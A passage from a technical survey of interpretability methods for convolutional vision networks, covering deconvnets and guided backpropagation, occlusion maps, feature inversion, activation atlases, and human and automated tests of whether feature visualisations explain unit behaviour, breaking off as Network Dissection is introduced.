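\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&43\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&43\\0&86&129\end{pmatrix}
$$

The pattern is the filter, and the photograph determined only its position and strength. In a deep network, the photograph has much more influence on the result because many switches set by the photograph arrange many overlapping filters.

Zeiler and Fergus applied this to the nine strongest activations of each channel in a network much like AlexNet. For one channel in layer 5, the nine crops seemed to have little in common, but the projections emphasised the grass in the background. In AlexNet's second layer, the projections showed artefacts that Zeiler and Fergus attributed to the first layer's stride of four pixels. Reducing that stride to two and the first layer's filters from 11×11 to 7×7 removed the artefacts and improved accuracy.

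They also ran an occlusion test, sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording how the network's activity changed. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face weakened the most active channel of layer 5 and changed the predicted class to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. The most active channel is therefore not always the most important for the prediction.

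### How much of the projection comes from the unit

Several later papers found that projections of this kind depend more on the photograph than on the unit. The deconvnet differs from an ordinary gradient only in how it passes backwards through a ReLU. Let $y$ be the value that entered the ReLU on the forward pass and $R$ the signal arriving from above on the way back. The signal that continues downwards is

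$$
\underbrace{R\,[y>0]}_{\text{gradient}},\qquad
\underbrace{\max(R,0)}_{\text{deconvnet}},\qquad
\underbrace{\max(R,0)\,[y>0]}_{\text{guided backpropagation}},
$$

where $[y>0]$ is 1 if $y$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Guided backpropagation, which combines the two rules, comes from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), whose starting point was that the deconvnet does not always work well in networks without max pooling.

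Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed what these rules do in a network that has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer with random filters, followed by class scores with random weights. If the filter weights have standard deviation $c$, then for an image patch $y$ the average contribution of a filter $w$ that counts only when it responds is

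$$
\mathbb{E}\big[w\,[w\cdot y>0]\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}.
$$

Filters that respond to a patch all point partly in its direction, and their other components are random, so these cancel out when the filters are added together. Guided backpropagation adds these filters using only positive weights from above, so it approximately redraws the photograph, whichever class score it starts from. The gradient also uses the negative weights, which makes the sum noise. The deconvnet includes filters that did not respond, so it also produces noise in a network without max pooling. Max-pooling switches mostly select positions where a filter did respond, so with them the deconvnet redraws the photograph too. This would explain why the deconvnet works poorly without max pooling.

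Nie and colleagues used a trained VGG-16 to compute gradient, deconvnet and guided maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs. The gradient maps for the two classes differed far more than the deconvnet or guided maps did. In another test, they changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the deconvnet and guided maps hardly changed.

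These experiments started from class scores, but Mahendran and Vedaldi also tested internal units in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. They kept the switches and ReLU states that AlexNet had produced for a photograph of a house, and replaced the most active neuron with a random one, or with a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The projections barely changed, particularly in the deepest layers. They note that activation maximisation avoids this problem because it starts from noise and recomputes the switches at every step.

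In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. The guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even with every layer randomised, while the gradient maps changed. They did not test the deconvnet. Two other studies suggest that training does affect guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues found that it reproduced every detail of the photograph in a random VGG-16, but left out much of the background in a trained one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the randomisation test depends on the data. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object in the trained network, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

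Zeiler and Fergus's projections contain information about the unit, but much of it comes from the choice of photographs, which are the ones that excite the unit most. Their occlusion test provides separate evidence. When the grey square covered the region that appeared in a projection, the channel's activity fell sharply. In the few examples they show, this confirms which region excites the channel, but not the exact pattern within it. Confirming that the layer-5 channel detects grass would require covering the grass and measuring the channel's response.

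### Occlusion maps and the object detectors in scene classifiers

Occlusion needs no backward pass. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), such methods treat the layers below the unit as a black box, so the criticisms of the deconvnet do not apply to them.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used occlusion to measure how much of the image a unit responds to. They compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained on the 1,000 ImageNet categories and the other on 205 kinds of scene from 2.4 million Places photographs. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most from a set of 200,000. They then slid an 11×11 patch of random pixels across each image, three pixels at a time, which produced about 5,000 altered copies per image. They mapped the change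 in activation at each patch position, centred each map on the point of highest activation, and averaged the maps.

| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured, scene network | Measured, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

The measured receptive fields grow much more slowly than the theoretical ones, and by pool5, the pooled output of the last convolutional layer, they are little more than a third as wide. But covering the image with small patches may underestimate their size. If a unit responds equally to either of two eyes, a patch that covers only one eye doesn't change its response, so neither eye appears on the map.

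Zhou and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, what each unit detected. The workers saw the unit's top 60 images, cut down to the regions that activated it. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit, and classified the theme as a simple element or colour, a texture, a surface, an object part, an object or a scene. Zhou and colleagues kept only the units for which more than 75% of the images fitted the theme, about 60% of each layer.

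In both networks, colours and simple elements were common in the early layers, and objects and scenes were common in the later ones. The scene network had more object detectors than the ImageNet network, although its training labels named only scenes. Of the 256 units in the scene network's pool5 layer, 115 did not detect objects. Among the rest, fifteen detected buildings, nine people and six lamps, each a different type. In the ImageNet network, fifteen pool5 units detected dogs.

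Zhou and colleagues considered two explanations for which objects get detectors. The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a set of annotated scenes. It correlated at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object, which suggests that usefulness for the task matters more than frequency. A separate experiment also indicates that the network relies on objects. The researchers removed objects from a photograph one by one, always choosing the object whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene category, until the network misclassified the scene. The bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms, but the wall in only 28%.

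The counts of object detectors are based on narrower evidence than the word "detector" suggests. Each unit's top 60 images are only 0.03% of the collection, and a unit could pass with 14 of them off the theme. The top images also don't show how often a lamp fails to activate a lamp unit. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this by using pool5 units to outline objects in annotated photographs, which worked very well for many units. Network Dissection later replaced the workers' judgments with measured overlap between a unit's activity and labelled regions.

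### Inverting a whole layer

Feature inversion starts from the activations of a whole layer and looks for an image that would produce them. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, did this by optimisation. If $\Phi(x)$ is the list of activations that image $x$ produces in the layer, and $\Phi_0$ is the list recorded from a photograph, they look for

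$$
x^*=\arg\min_x\;\frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2}+\lambda R(x).
$$

The search proceeds as in activation maximisation, and $R$ combines variants of the norm and total variation penalties.

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of CaffeNet for 100 photographs. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were faithful but became fuzzier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers were collages of similar parts. For example, the reconstruction of a flamingo showed several flamingos of different sizes in different places. They measured the error in activations rather than in pixels, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two photographs. By this measure, the last layer was the easiest to invert, with an error of 8.5%, because many different images produce nearly the same 1,000 class scores. With a much weaker penalty, the search still matched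 the activations very accurately, but the results hardly looked like photographs.

Inversion also works on part of a layer. AlexNet's first few layers contain two groups of channels with no connections between them. Reconstructions from one group contained mostly coarse colour, and those from the other contained mostly fine detail in brightness. The designers had separated the groups, but the training did not directly encourage this difference.

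Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, a decoder, to predict the photograph from the activations. Because it minimises the squared pixel error, the ideal decoder returns the average of all natural images that could have produced those activations:

$$
\hat f(\phi_0)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,x\mid\Phi(x)=\phi_0\,].
$$

Only what these images have in common stays sharp in the decoder's reconstructions. Once trained, the decoder takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for optimisation. Its reconstructions were blurry, but they preserved colours and the rough positions of objects even when its only input was the class scores. The optimised images from the higher layers had lost both. The two results are compatible because optimisation returns any image that matches, while the decoder estimates what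 is typical of the photographs that match.

A decoder can also supply information that the layer does not contain. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders on hand-designed features computed from greyscale images, the decoders often coloured grass and sky correctly, which they must have inferred from the content. Such added information is harder to notice when a decoder produces sharper images. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) attributes the blur in decoded images to averaging and presents a decoder that avoids it, but a sharp detail in the output may be only one of many that fit the activations.

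A layer may contain information that later layers don't use. Suppose a layer has two units, one that measures shape and one that measures colour, and every class score depends only on the first. A decoder could recover the colour perfectly, although changing it would never affect a prediction. Inversion therefore measures what a layer retains. To find out whether the network uses colour, one has to change it and see whether the scores change. The class scores are a special case because they are the network's output. If colour can be recovered from them, they must vary with colour or with something that accompanies it, though perhaps too little to change which class scores highest.

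### Activation atlases

Inversion shows one photograph at a time. An activation atlas applies it to averages over many photographs to give an overview of a layer. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, built atlases of Inception V1 as follows:

1. Run a million training photographs through the network and record the activations of all the layer's channels at one random position in each. In some layers this gives a million lists of 512 numbers.
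2. Arrange the lists on a plane with UMAP or t-SNE, algorithms that place similar lists close together.
3. Divide the plane into a grid and average the lists in each cell.
4. For each average $v$, synthesise an image whose activations $h$ point in the same direction, by maximising $(h\cdot v)^{n+1}/(\|h\|\|v\|)^n$. A larger $n$ gives more weight to the direction and less to the strength of the activations.
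5. Label each cell with the class it supports most, which they estimate from the gradient of the class scores.

The cells therefore show combinations of units that are active together on real photographs. Across the atlas of mixed4c, the cells change from animal heads to fur, then to legs, bare ground, beaches and water. In mixed4d, the cells that contribute most to "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water.

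Carter and colleagues also used the atlases to predict mistakes. Among the cells that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale", one resembled both a shark's mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark. They tried each of ten such patches on 1,000 photographs, and the network's classification changed to the intended class for about two in five photographs. These results are stronger evidence than the atlas alone because they test a prediction on altered images. Carter and colleagues caution that not every comparison between classes yields a working patch.

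The atlas depends on choices unrelated to the network, such as the layout algorithm and the grid size. A cell can average activations that are not close together in the original space, so its image may represent a combination that no photograph produces. A coarse grid can also hide a feature. The atlas does not show how individual units form the combinations it displays.

Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, tested whether experts can read atlases of a pathology model. The model was a vision transformer, not a convolutional network, with a classifier trained on microscope images of tissue. Four pathologists independently assigned a tissue or cancer type to each grid cell of an atlas. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for complete agreement), was 0.58 for nine kinds of colorectal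 tissue and 0.82 for five cancers, with colon and rectal cancer counted as one. For eleven cancers, it was 0.37 when all adenocarcinomas (cancers of gland-forming tissue) counted as one group and 0.11 when the pathologists had to tell them apart.

Gustav and colleagues attribute the low values to the difficulty of the categories rather than to the visualisations, because the pathologists also agreed less about real images when the categories were finer. Their other results suggest that synthesis also lowers agreement. On the nine tissues, agreement was 0.75 for real images but 0.31 for images synthesised to maximise a class score. They chose layer 14 of the transformer for the atlases after inspecting all 24, partly because the classes separated well there, so other layers might be harder to read. They describe the synthetic images as exploratory summaries of what the model has learned, not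 as causal explanations of its decisions.

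## Whether synthetic images show what a unit does on natural images

The pathologists agreed less about synthetic images than about real ones, but agreement is an indirect measure because several people can share a wrong interpretation. Prediction is a more direct test. If a synthetic image shows what a unit responds to, people who have seen it should be able to predict which new photographs will activate the unit. They should also do better than people who have seen only the unit's top-activating images, which are much easier to obtain.

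### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on channels of Inception V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw two ImageNet photographs in each trial, one that activated the channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to say which activated it more. Reference images for the same channel appeared beside them, usually nine with high activations and nine with low ones. The references were either other photographs or synthetic images made with the Fourier method of *Feature Visualization* and a term that rewards diversity.

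Ten people with experience of convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right in 82% of trials with synthetic references, 92% with photographs, and close to the 50% expected by chance with no references. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. Guessing narrows the gap between the two accuracies, because half of all guesses are right. If a participant knows the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest, they are right in $k+(1-k)/2$ of all trials, so 82% corresponds to $k=64\%$ and 92% to $k=84\%$.

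A second experiment had 23 participants and 80 channels. With nine references of each kind, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. With a single high-activation reference, it was about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Papers often illustrate a unit with one synthetic image, so 65% may be the better guide to what a reader learns from it. Participants would reach that accuracy by knowing the answer in 30% of trials and guessing in the rest.

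The choice of participants and channels doesn't seem to explain the gap. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants were slightly more accurate on channels that *Feature Visualization* had singled out as easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was not significant, and photographs still led to higher accuracy than synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not explain how they had done it.

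Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references, because the test images are also photographs with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural inputs. That is a good reason to prefer photographs in practice, but it doesn't show that participants learned what causes the activation. If the top images of a bird detector all show birds on branches, a participant who looks for branches will choose correctly.

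### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

*Feature Visualization* claims that synthesis has the advantage of separating the bird from the branch. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim with a harder task. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a channel of Inception V1. In each copy, a plain square 90 pixels wide covered about a sixth of the 224-pixel image. One copy had the square where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. Knowing that birds and branches tend to appear together doesn't help with this task, because both are in the same photograph.

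Fifty crowdworkers took the test with each of five kinds of reference:

- nine synthetic images
- nine top-activating photographs
- five photographs and four synthetic images
- nine photographs with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most to the channel
- no references

Accuracy was 67% with synthetic images, between 66% and 67% with the other three kinds of image, and 60% with no references. Only the 60% figure differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers. Two simple rules that ignore the channel came close, each scoring 63%. One chooses the copy in which the main object is less hidden, and the other chooses the copy whose square covers the less varied region.

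Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did, and combining the two brought no improvement. Photographs also lost the lead they had in the earlier experiment. Part of that lead may have come from matching whole scenes, which is useless when both test images show the same scene.

The task may also have been too hard for any reference to make much difference. Accuracy rose with the difference in activation between the two copies, and this difference varied widely. A square of fixed size can't exactly cover the part of the image that matters. The experiment provides no evidence that synthesis has a causal advantage, but it tested only a small sample of channels in one network, and a finer intervention might have revealed such an advantage.

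### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Networks larger than Inception V1 might have units that are easier to understand, because a network with more units has less need for superposition. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the same task of choosing between two photographs. Over 1,900 crowdworkers gave more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks. The networks ranged in size from Inception V1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

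Accuracy with photographs as references was about 80% for all nine networks, and none was easier to interpret than Inception V1. Synthetic references were less helpful than photographs for every network. They worked much better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes than for an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the finding that such networks produce less noise. Photographs were still far more helpful for the adversarially trained network. Synthetic images may have done worse partly because of their settings, which earlier researchers had mostly tuned on Inception V1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but could not revisit every choice.

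In all these trials, the test photographs came from the very ends of the unit's range. For ResNet-50 and one of the networks with more training data, the researchers repeated the experiment with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. With photographs as references, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes did not reliably stay easy to predict with less extreme photographs.

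This comparison would be unfair if the strongest activations had a different cause from the slightly weaker ones. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this because the activations taper off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top. But a unit that responds very strongly to cats and somewhat less strongly to cars could also have a smooth distribution if the two ranges overlap. References that show only cats would then mislead people about the cars, and would still describe the unit incompletely.

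### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

These experiments are expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the two-photograph task with DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity trained to agree with human judgments. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the reference images with high and low activations, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two test photographs, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between photograph $q$ and the images in $E$. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

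$$
p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.
$$

The expression in square brackets is positive when $q^+$ is more similar to the high-activation references, relative to the low-activation ones, than $q^-$ is. Suppose $q^+$ has an average similarity of 0.60 to the high-activation references and 0.40 to the low-activation ones, and $q^-$ has 0.45 and 0.50. The expression is then 0.25, and with $\alpha=6$ the probability $p$ is 82%. The researchers set $\alpha$ using 5% of the units from the human experiment. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of test photographs.

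The score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80 across units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows, and at 0.98 across networks. Zimmermann and colleagues then tested whether it could predict accuracy on units that people had not judged before. In Inception V1 and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 such units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and tested them with 236 participants. The scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.85.

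They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. Inception V1 scored highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower (correlation −0.54). In a ResNet-50 they trained themselves, the average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data and then declined. They suggest that simple detectors for colours and plain shapes appear first and that more complex ones later replace them. In a first comparison, they found no systematic difference between original units and sparse-autoencoder features.

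These results use photographs as references, so they reveal little about synthetic images. They measure whether the photographs that excite a unit look alike and differ from those that don't. Even an untrained network scores above chance, because many of its random units respond to colour. DreamSim compares images without modelling what activates a unit, yet its similarity scores are enough to predict where people succeed. Participants in the human experiments may well choose between two photographs in much the same way, by similarity.

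### Whether a visualisation activates the same units as a photograph

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone who can modify a network can make its visualisations misleading while hardly changing its accuracy. They then looked for a similar mismatch in an unmodified network. They reasoned that a good visualisation of the class "cat" should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

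They tested this on class visualisations for Inception V1, again made with the method of *Feature Visualization*. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce, which is high if the same units are relatively active for both. Let $r_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ the average for photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{vis}}$ the average between a class visualisation and photographs of its class. The result on their scale is

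$$
\frac{r_{\text{vis}}-r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{diff}}}.
$$

If the three correlations were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.32, for example, the result would be 0.1. A value of 1 means that the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. The values were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

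Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. Low similarity in the earliest layers is weak evidence for this, since synthetic images have unnatural colours and textures, and the researchers accept that such differences would be harmless. Their stronger evidence comes from the middle layers, where Olah and colleagues had described detectors for object parts and other complex patterns. If a cat visualisation activates these layers no more like a cat photograph than a pizza photograph does, it can't be a good guide to how the network gets from pixels to "cat".

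But the correlation gives every unit in a layer the same weight, so it would be low for a visualisation that activated the few units that matter most for "cat" but differed from photographs in hundreds of others. It could also be high in the late layers even if the similar activations there arose in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat passing this check as necessary but not sufficient for a method to be trustworthy.

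The check works for class outputs because we know which photographs should activate them, but an internal channel has no agreed class. The result also covers only one way of synthesising images. MACO might do better, since Fel and colleagues found that its images were closer to photographs in the intermediate layers of the network they studied.

### How much a maximum can reveal

A better search might produce images that pass this check. Geirhos and colleagues also ask whether any method based on maximisation could offer a guarantee, even if it always found the true maximum and minimum. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that takes a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The visualisation provides the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$, and the activations themselves, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. A user who understands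 the unit should be able to use these four items to predict $f(x)$ for other inputs.

There is always a crude way to do this, which is to predict the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ for every input. The error is then never more than $(f_{\max}-f_{\min})/2$. The theorem states that no other rule can guarantee anything better. For any rule $D$ and any function $f$ in the class under study, there is another function $f'$ in that class with the same four items for which

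$$
\max_x\,\big|f'(x)-D(x)\big|\;\ge\;\frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2},
$$

where $D(x)$ is the rule's prediction for input $x$. This holds for neural networks in general, for trained neural networks, for piecewise linear functions and for monotonic functions. A second theorem states that for the same classes the user cannot even be sure of telling whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

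The functions $x^{10}$ and $x^{0.1}$ on the interval from 0 to 1 show why. Both increase from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, so a user who sees only the extremes can't tell them apart. At $x=0.5$, however, the first is 0.001 and the second is 0.93. The first describes a unit that responds only to inputs very near its optimum, while the second describes one that responds to almost anything. Any single prediction at $x=0.5$ is wrong by at least 0.46 for one of the two functions, and more extreme powers bring this minimum error arbitrarily close to 0.5.

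Even linear functions can hide such differences if they have more than one input. Take

$$
f(x,y)=wx+(1-w)y
$$

with $w$ between 0 and 1. Its minimum is 0 at (0, 0) and its maximum is 1 at (1, 1), whatever $w$ is. At (1, 0) its value is $w$, which could be 0.01 or 0.99. The visualisation shows that both inputs raise the activation but not which of them matters.

This last failure depends on how the search limits the inputs. If the search fixes their norm instead, as Erhan and colleagues did, the best input for a linear unit points in the direction of its weights. The highest and lowest activations then determine the length of the weight vector and the constant term, so the visualisation describes the unit completely. This doesn't hold for deeper units, so fixing the norm doesn't solve the problem in general.

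The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every function in a class. It concerns the error at the worst input, which may be an image nobody will ever meet, rather than the typical error for trained units. A rule could therefore predict most units well on most photographs without contradicting the theorem. Experiments like those above measure how well people do in practice. People did fairly well at the extremes, but with synthetic images they did hardly better than chance at the 99th percentile. The theorem helps explain why success at the extremes need not carry over to the rest of the range.

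More knowledge about the function can help. If a user knows that activations change only slowly as the input changes, the extremes can show which end of the range a new input is closer to. More measurements also help. A single activation recorded at $x=0.5$ would distinguish $x^{10}$ from $x^{0.1}$, and researchers can easily record a unit's activation on thousands of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always alongside other evidence such as photographs.

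### Matching real activations instead of maximising

Some recent methods give up maximisation. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, look for an image whose activations are distributed like those of real photographs:

1. Choose reference images. For a class, these are random photographs of that class. For an internal unit, they are the patches of photographs that excite it most, each from a different photograph.
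2. Pass the references through the network. For each channel in a few chosen layers, sort the values in the feature map from highest to lowest, and average the sorted lists over the references.
3. Do the same sorting for the current synthetic image. The position with its highest value gets the highest averaged value as its target, the next position gets the next value, and so on.
4. Adjust the pixels to reduce the squared difference between the values and their targets, and repeat from step 3.

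Suppose a channel has four positions, and the sorted responses from two reference images are 7, 2, 0, 0 and 5, 0, 0, 0. Their average is 6, 1, 0, 0. If the synthetic image currently gives 6, 5, 3 and 4, the targets for those positions are 6, 1, 0 and 0, so the strongest response stays the same and the other three must fall. Matching these targets discourages the repeated fragments that maximisation tends to produce, because a second or third copy of an object creates more high values than the reference images have. Sorting ignores where the values occur, so the object can appear anywhere.

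Matching every channel would also reproduce features unrelated to the unit, such as any grass in the photographs that excite a beak detector. For internal units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before sorting. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes the scores by tracing the target unit's activation backwards and dividing it among the lower units that contributed to it. Small penalties on norm and total variation remove remaining noise.

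Görgün and colleagues compared class images from four methods. One of them, DeepInversion, maximises a class score but also matches the statistics of activations on real images. They passed the images generated for ResNet-50 back to that network, and also used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to choose a class name for each image.

| Method | ResNet-50 recognises its own images | CLIP recognises images for ResNet-50 | CLIP recognises images for ViT-L-16 |
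|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21% | 7% | 2% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% | 4% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 30% | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% | 68% |
| Real photographs | – | 69% | 65% |

VITAL's images for ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer, were slightly easier for CLIP to recognise than the real photographs. The figures for MACO are much lower than those of Fel and colleagues, who found that other classifiers recognised most of MACO's images for a later version of ResNet-50. Differences in the networks and settings may explain this gap, but it is large enough to be a reason not to rely on one group's scores for another group's method.

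The researchers also ran a user study with 58 participants. In the first part, participants rated how well an image fitted a class name. In the second, they saw the real image patches that most excite an internal unit and rated how well a synthetic image matched them. In the third, they described a class image without seeing its name, and the researchers used a text model to compare each description with the true class name. VITAL did best in all three parts. In the third, its median similarity to the class name was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods, and the lowest 5% of its images scored below about 0.5, compared with below about 0.25 for the other methods. VITAL also did best in a multiple-choice test similar to the second part.

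#### Sampling the photographs that excite a unit

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces the single best image with a probability distribution over images. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the activation of a feature. The method looks for the distribution $q$ that stays as close as possible to $p$ while its average activation reaches a chosen level $m$:

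$$
\min_q\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{q}[s(x)]\ge m.
$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution is

$$
q(x)\;\propto\;p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},
$$

where a larger $m$ requires a larger $\beta$. It has the same form as the product in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, with $e^{\beta s(x)}$ in place of the class probability.

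Suppose 90% of natural images have activation 0, 9% have activation 1 and 1% have activation 2. With $e^\beta=10$, the three groups get weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, or about 32%, 32% and 36% of the samples. Maximisation would show only images with activation 2. Keeping every photograph with an activation of at least 1 would give mostly images that only just pass the threshold, nine for each one with activation 2. The soft constraint avoids both effects, but nearly a third of the samples here don't activate the feature at all. A higher $\beta$ reduces that share.

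A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many steps, supplies $p$. At each step, the method predicts the finished image, calculates how changing its pixels would affect the feature's activation, and adjusts the image slightly to increase that activation. The tests used sparse features of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, so they don't establish how the method works on a classifier's channels.

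Four people and two AI models rated sets of four images for each of 100 features, without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 4 for how clearly the images shared a meaning, the human ratings averaged 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt. The AI raters also preferred the new method. But a set of images can share a clear meaning that has little to do with what activates the feature. The comparison also left out real top-activating photographs, which had beaten synthetic images in the earlier human experiments.

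### Whether real images supply part of the answer

VITAL's class images show how reference images can influence the result. The references for a class come from its label, so they contain the object whether or not the network uses it. In the face classifier from the first section, masking the mouth barely changed the score for lipstick, but VITAL would still start from photographs of people wearing lipstick. If any channel in the matched layers responds to mouths, the synthetic image is likely to show one. A user might then wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the lips, and high recognition rates would not reveal the mistake.

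The network still has some influence on the picture, because VITAL can reproduce only what the matched channels encode. In principle, if all the reference images share a property that the generated image lacks, these channels don't encode it. But the inversion experiments found that the early layers retain nearly everything about a photograph, so matching them filters out little. Relevance weights can remove features that the target doesn't depend on, but the result is then only as reliable as the relevance scores.

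The user study has a similar problem. Its second part asked how closely a synthetic image resembled the photographs that excite a unit most, but VITAL had used such photographs as its target. A high rating therefore shows that the method works as intended. To test whether the synthetic image adds anything, one could show one group the reference photographs alone and another group the same photographs with the synthetic image, then ask both groups to predict the unit's response to new photographs. The occlusion experiment made a similar comparison with the older Fourier images, and mixing them with photographs did not help.

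The distributional method doesn't need top-activating images, but it depends on the diffusion model's idea of a natural image. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that this can favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns to which a feature also responds. There is a further limit even if the diffusion model is perfect. Suppose a unit responds equally to every image that contains a boat and to nothing else. The factor $e^{\beta s(x)}$ is then the same for all boat images, so

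$$
q(\text{water}\mid\text{boat})=p(\text{water}\mid\text{boat}).
$$

If 90% of natural images with boats also contain water, so do 90% of the samples with boats. The samples correctly show which natural images excite the unit but, like real photographs, they don't show whether the water is necessary to excite it.

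## Correlating units and directions with known properties of images

If someone had marked every boat and every patch of water in a large set of photographs, a program could check whether a unit's activity correlates more with boats or with water. It could then repeat the check for every unit and for hundreds of other concepts.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into an algorithm for convolutional channels. They first merged five collections of labelled images into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, while most other labels mark individual pixels. A program added one of eleven colour names to every pixel. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

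The algorithm treats each channel as an attempt to outline each concept:

1. Run every image $x$ in Broden through the network and record the feature map $A_k(x)$ of channel $k$.
2. Pool the channel's values from all positions in all images, and find the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% exceed.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image, filling the gaps between known values with weighted averages.
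4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. They form the mask $M_k(x)$.
5. Compare this mask with the mask $L_c(x)$ of each concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), with both areas summed over the dataset:

$$
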